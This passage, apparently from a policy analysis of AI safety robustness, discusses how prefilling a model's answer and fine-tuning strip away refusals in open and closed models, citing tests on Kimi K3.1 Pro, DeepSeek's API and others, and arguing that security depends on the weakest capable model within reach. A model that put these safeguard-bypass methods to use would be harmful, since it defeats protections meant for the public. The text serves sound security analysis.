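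Openness matters more once attackers can write the start of the model's answer, known as prefilling, which anyone running the weights can do. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* found that this was enough to undo nearly all of the model's refusals. A closed provider can withdraw prefilling, as Anthropic did, but doesn't have to. DeepSeek's own API accepted prefilled answers in the attacks described in *Security Stress Test*, so the host's decisions also affect whether this attack is possible.

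Differences between developers shrink further after fine-tuning, which removed most refusals from all four companies' models in Murphy and colleagues' tests. A closed provider can still restrict its fine-tuning service, but once a model's weights are public, the developer's main remaining influence is over what the model can do.

The best predictor of one product's safety robustness differs from the best predictor of whether an attacker will get help from some model. A business choosing a model should look at the developer and the host. An attacker can try several models and use whichever one complies, so FAR.AI argues that security depends on the weakest capable model within reach. In July 2026, that model could have been a closed one, at a cost of $58. But xAI can fix Grok's service for everyone at once. SecureBio points out that even the strongest safeguards offer little practical security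 if highly capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.
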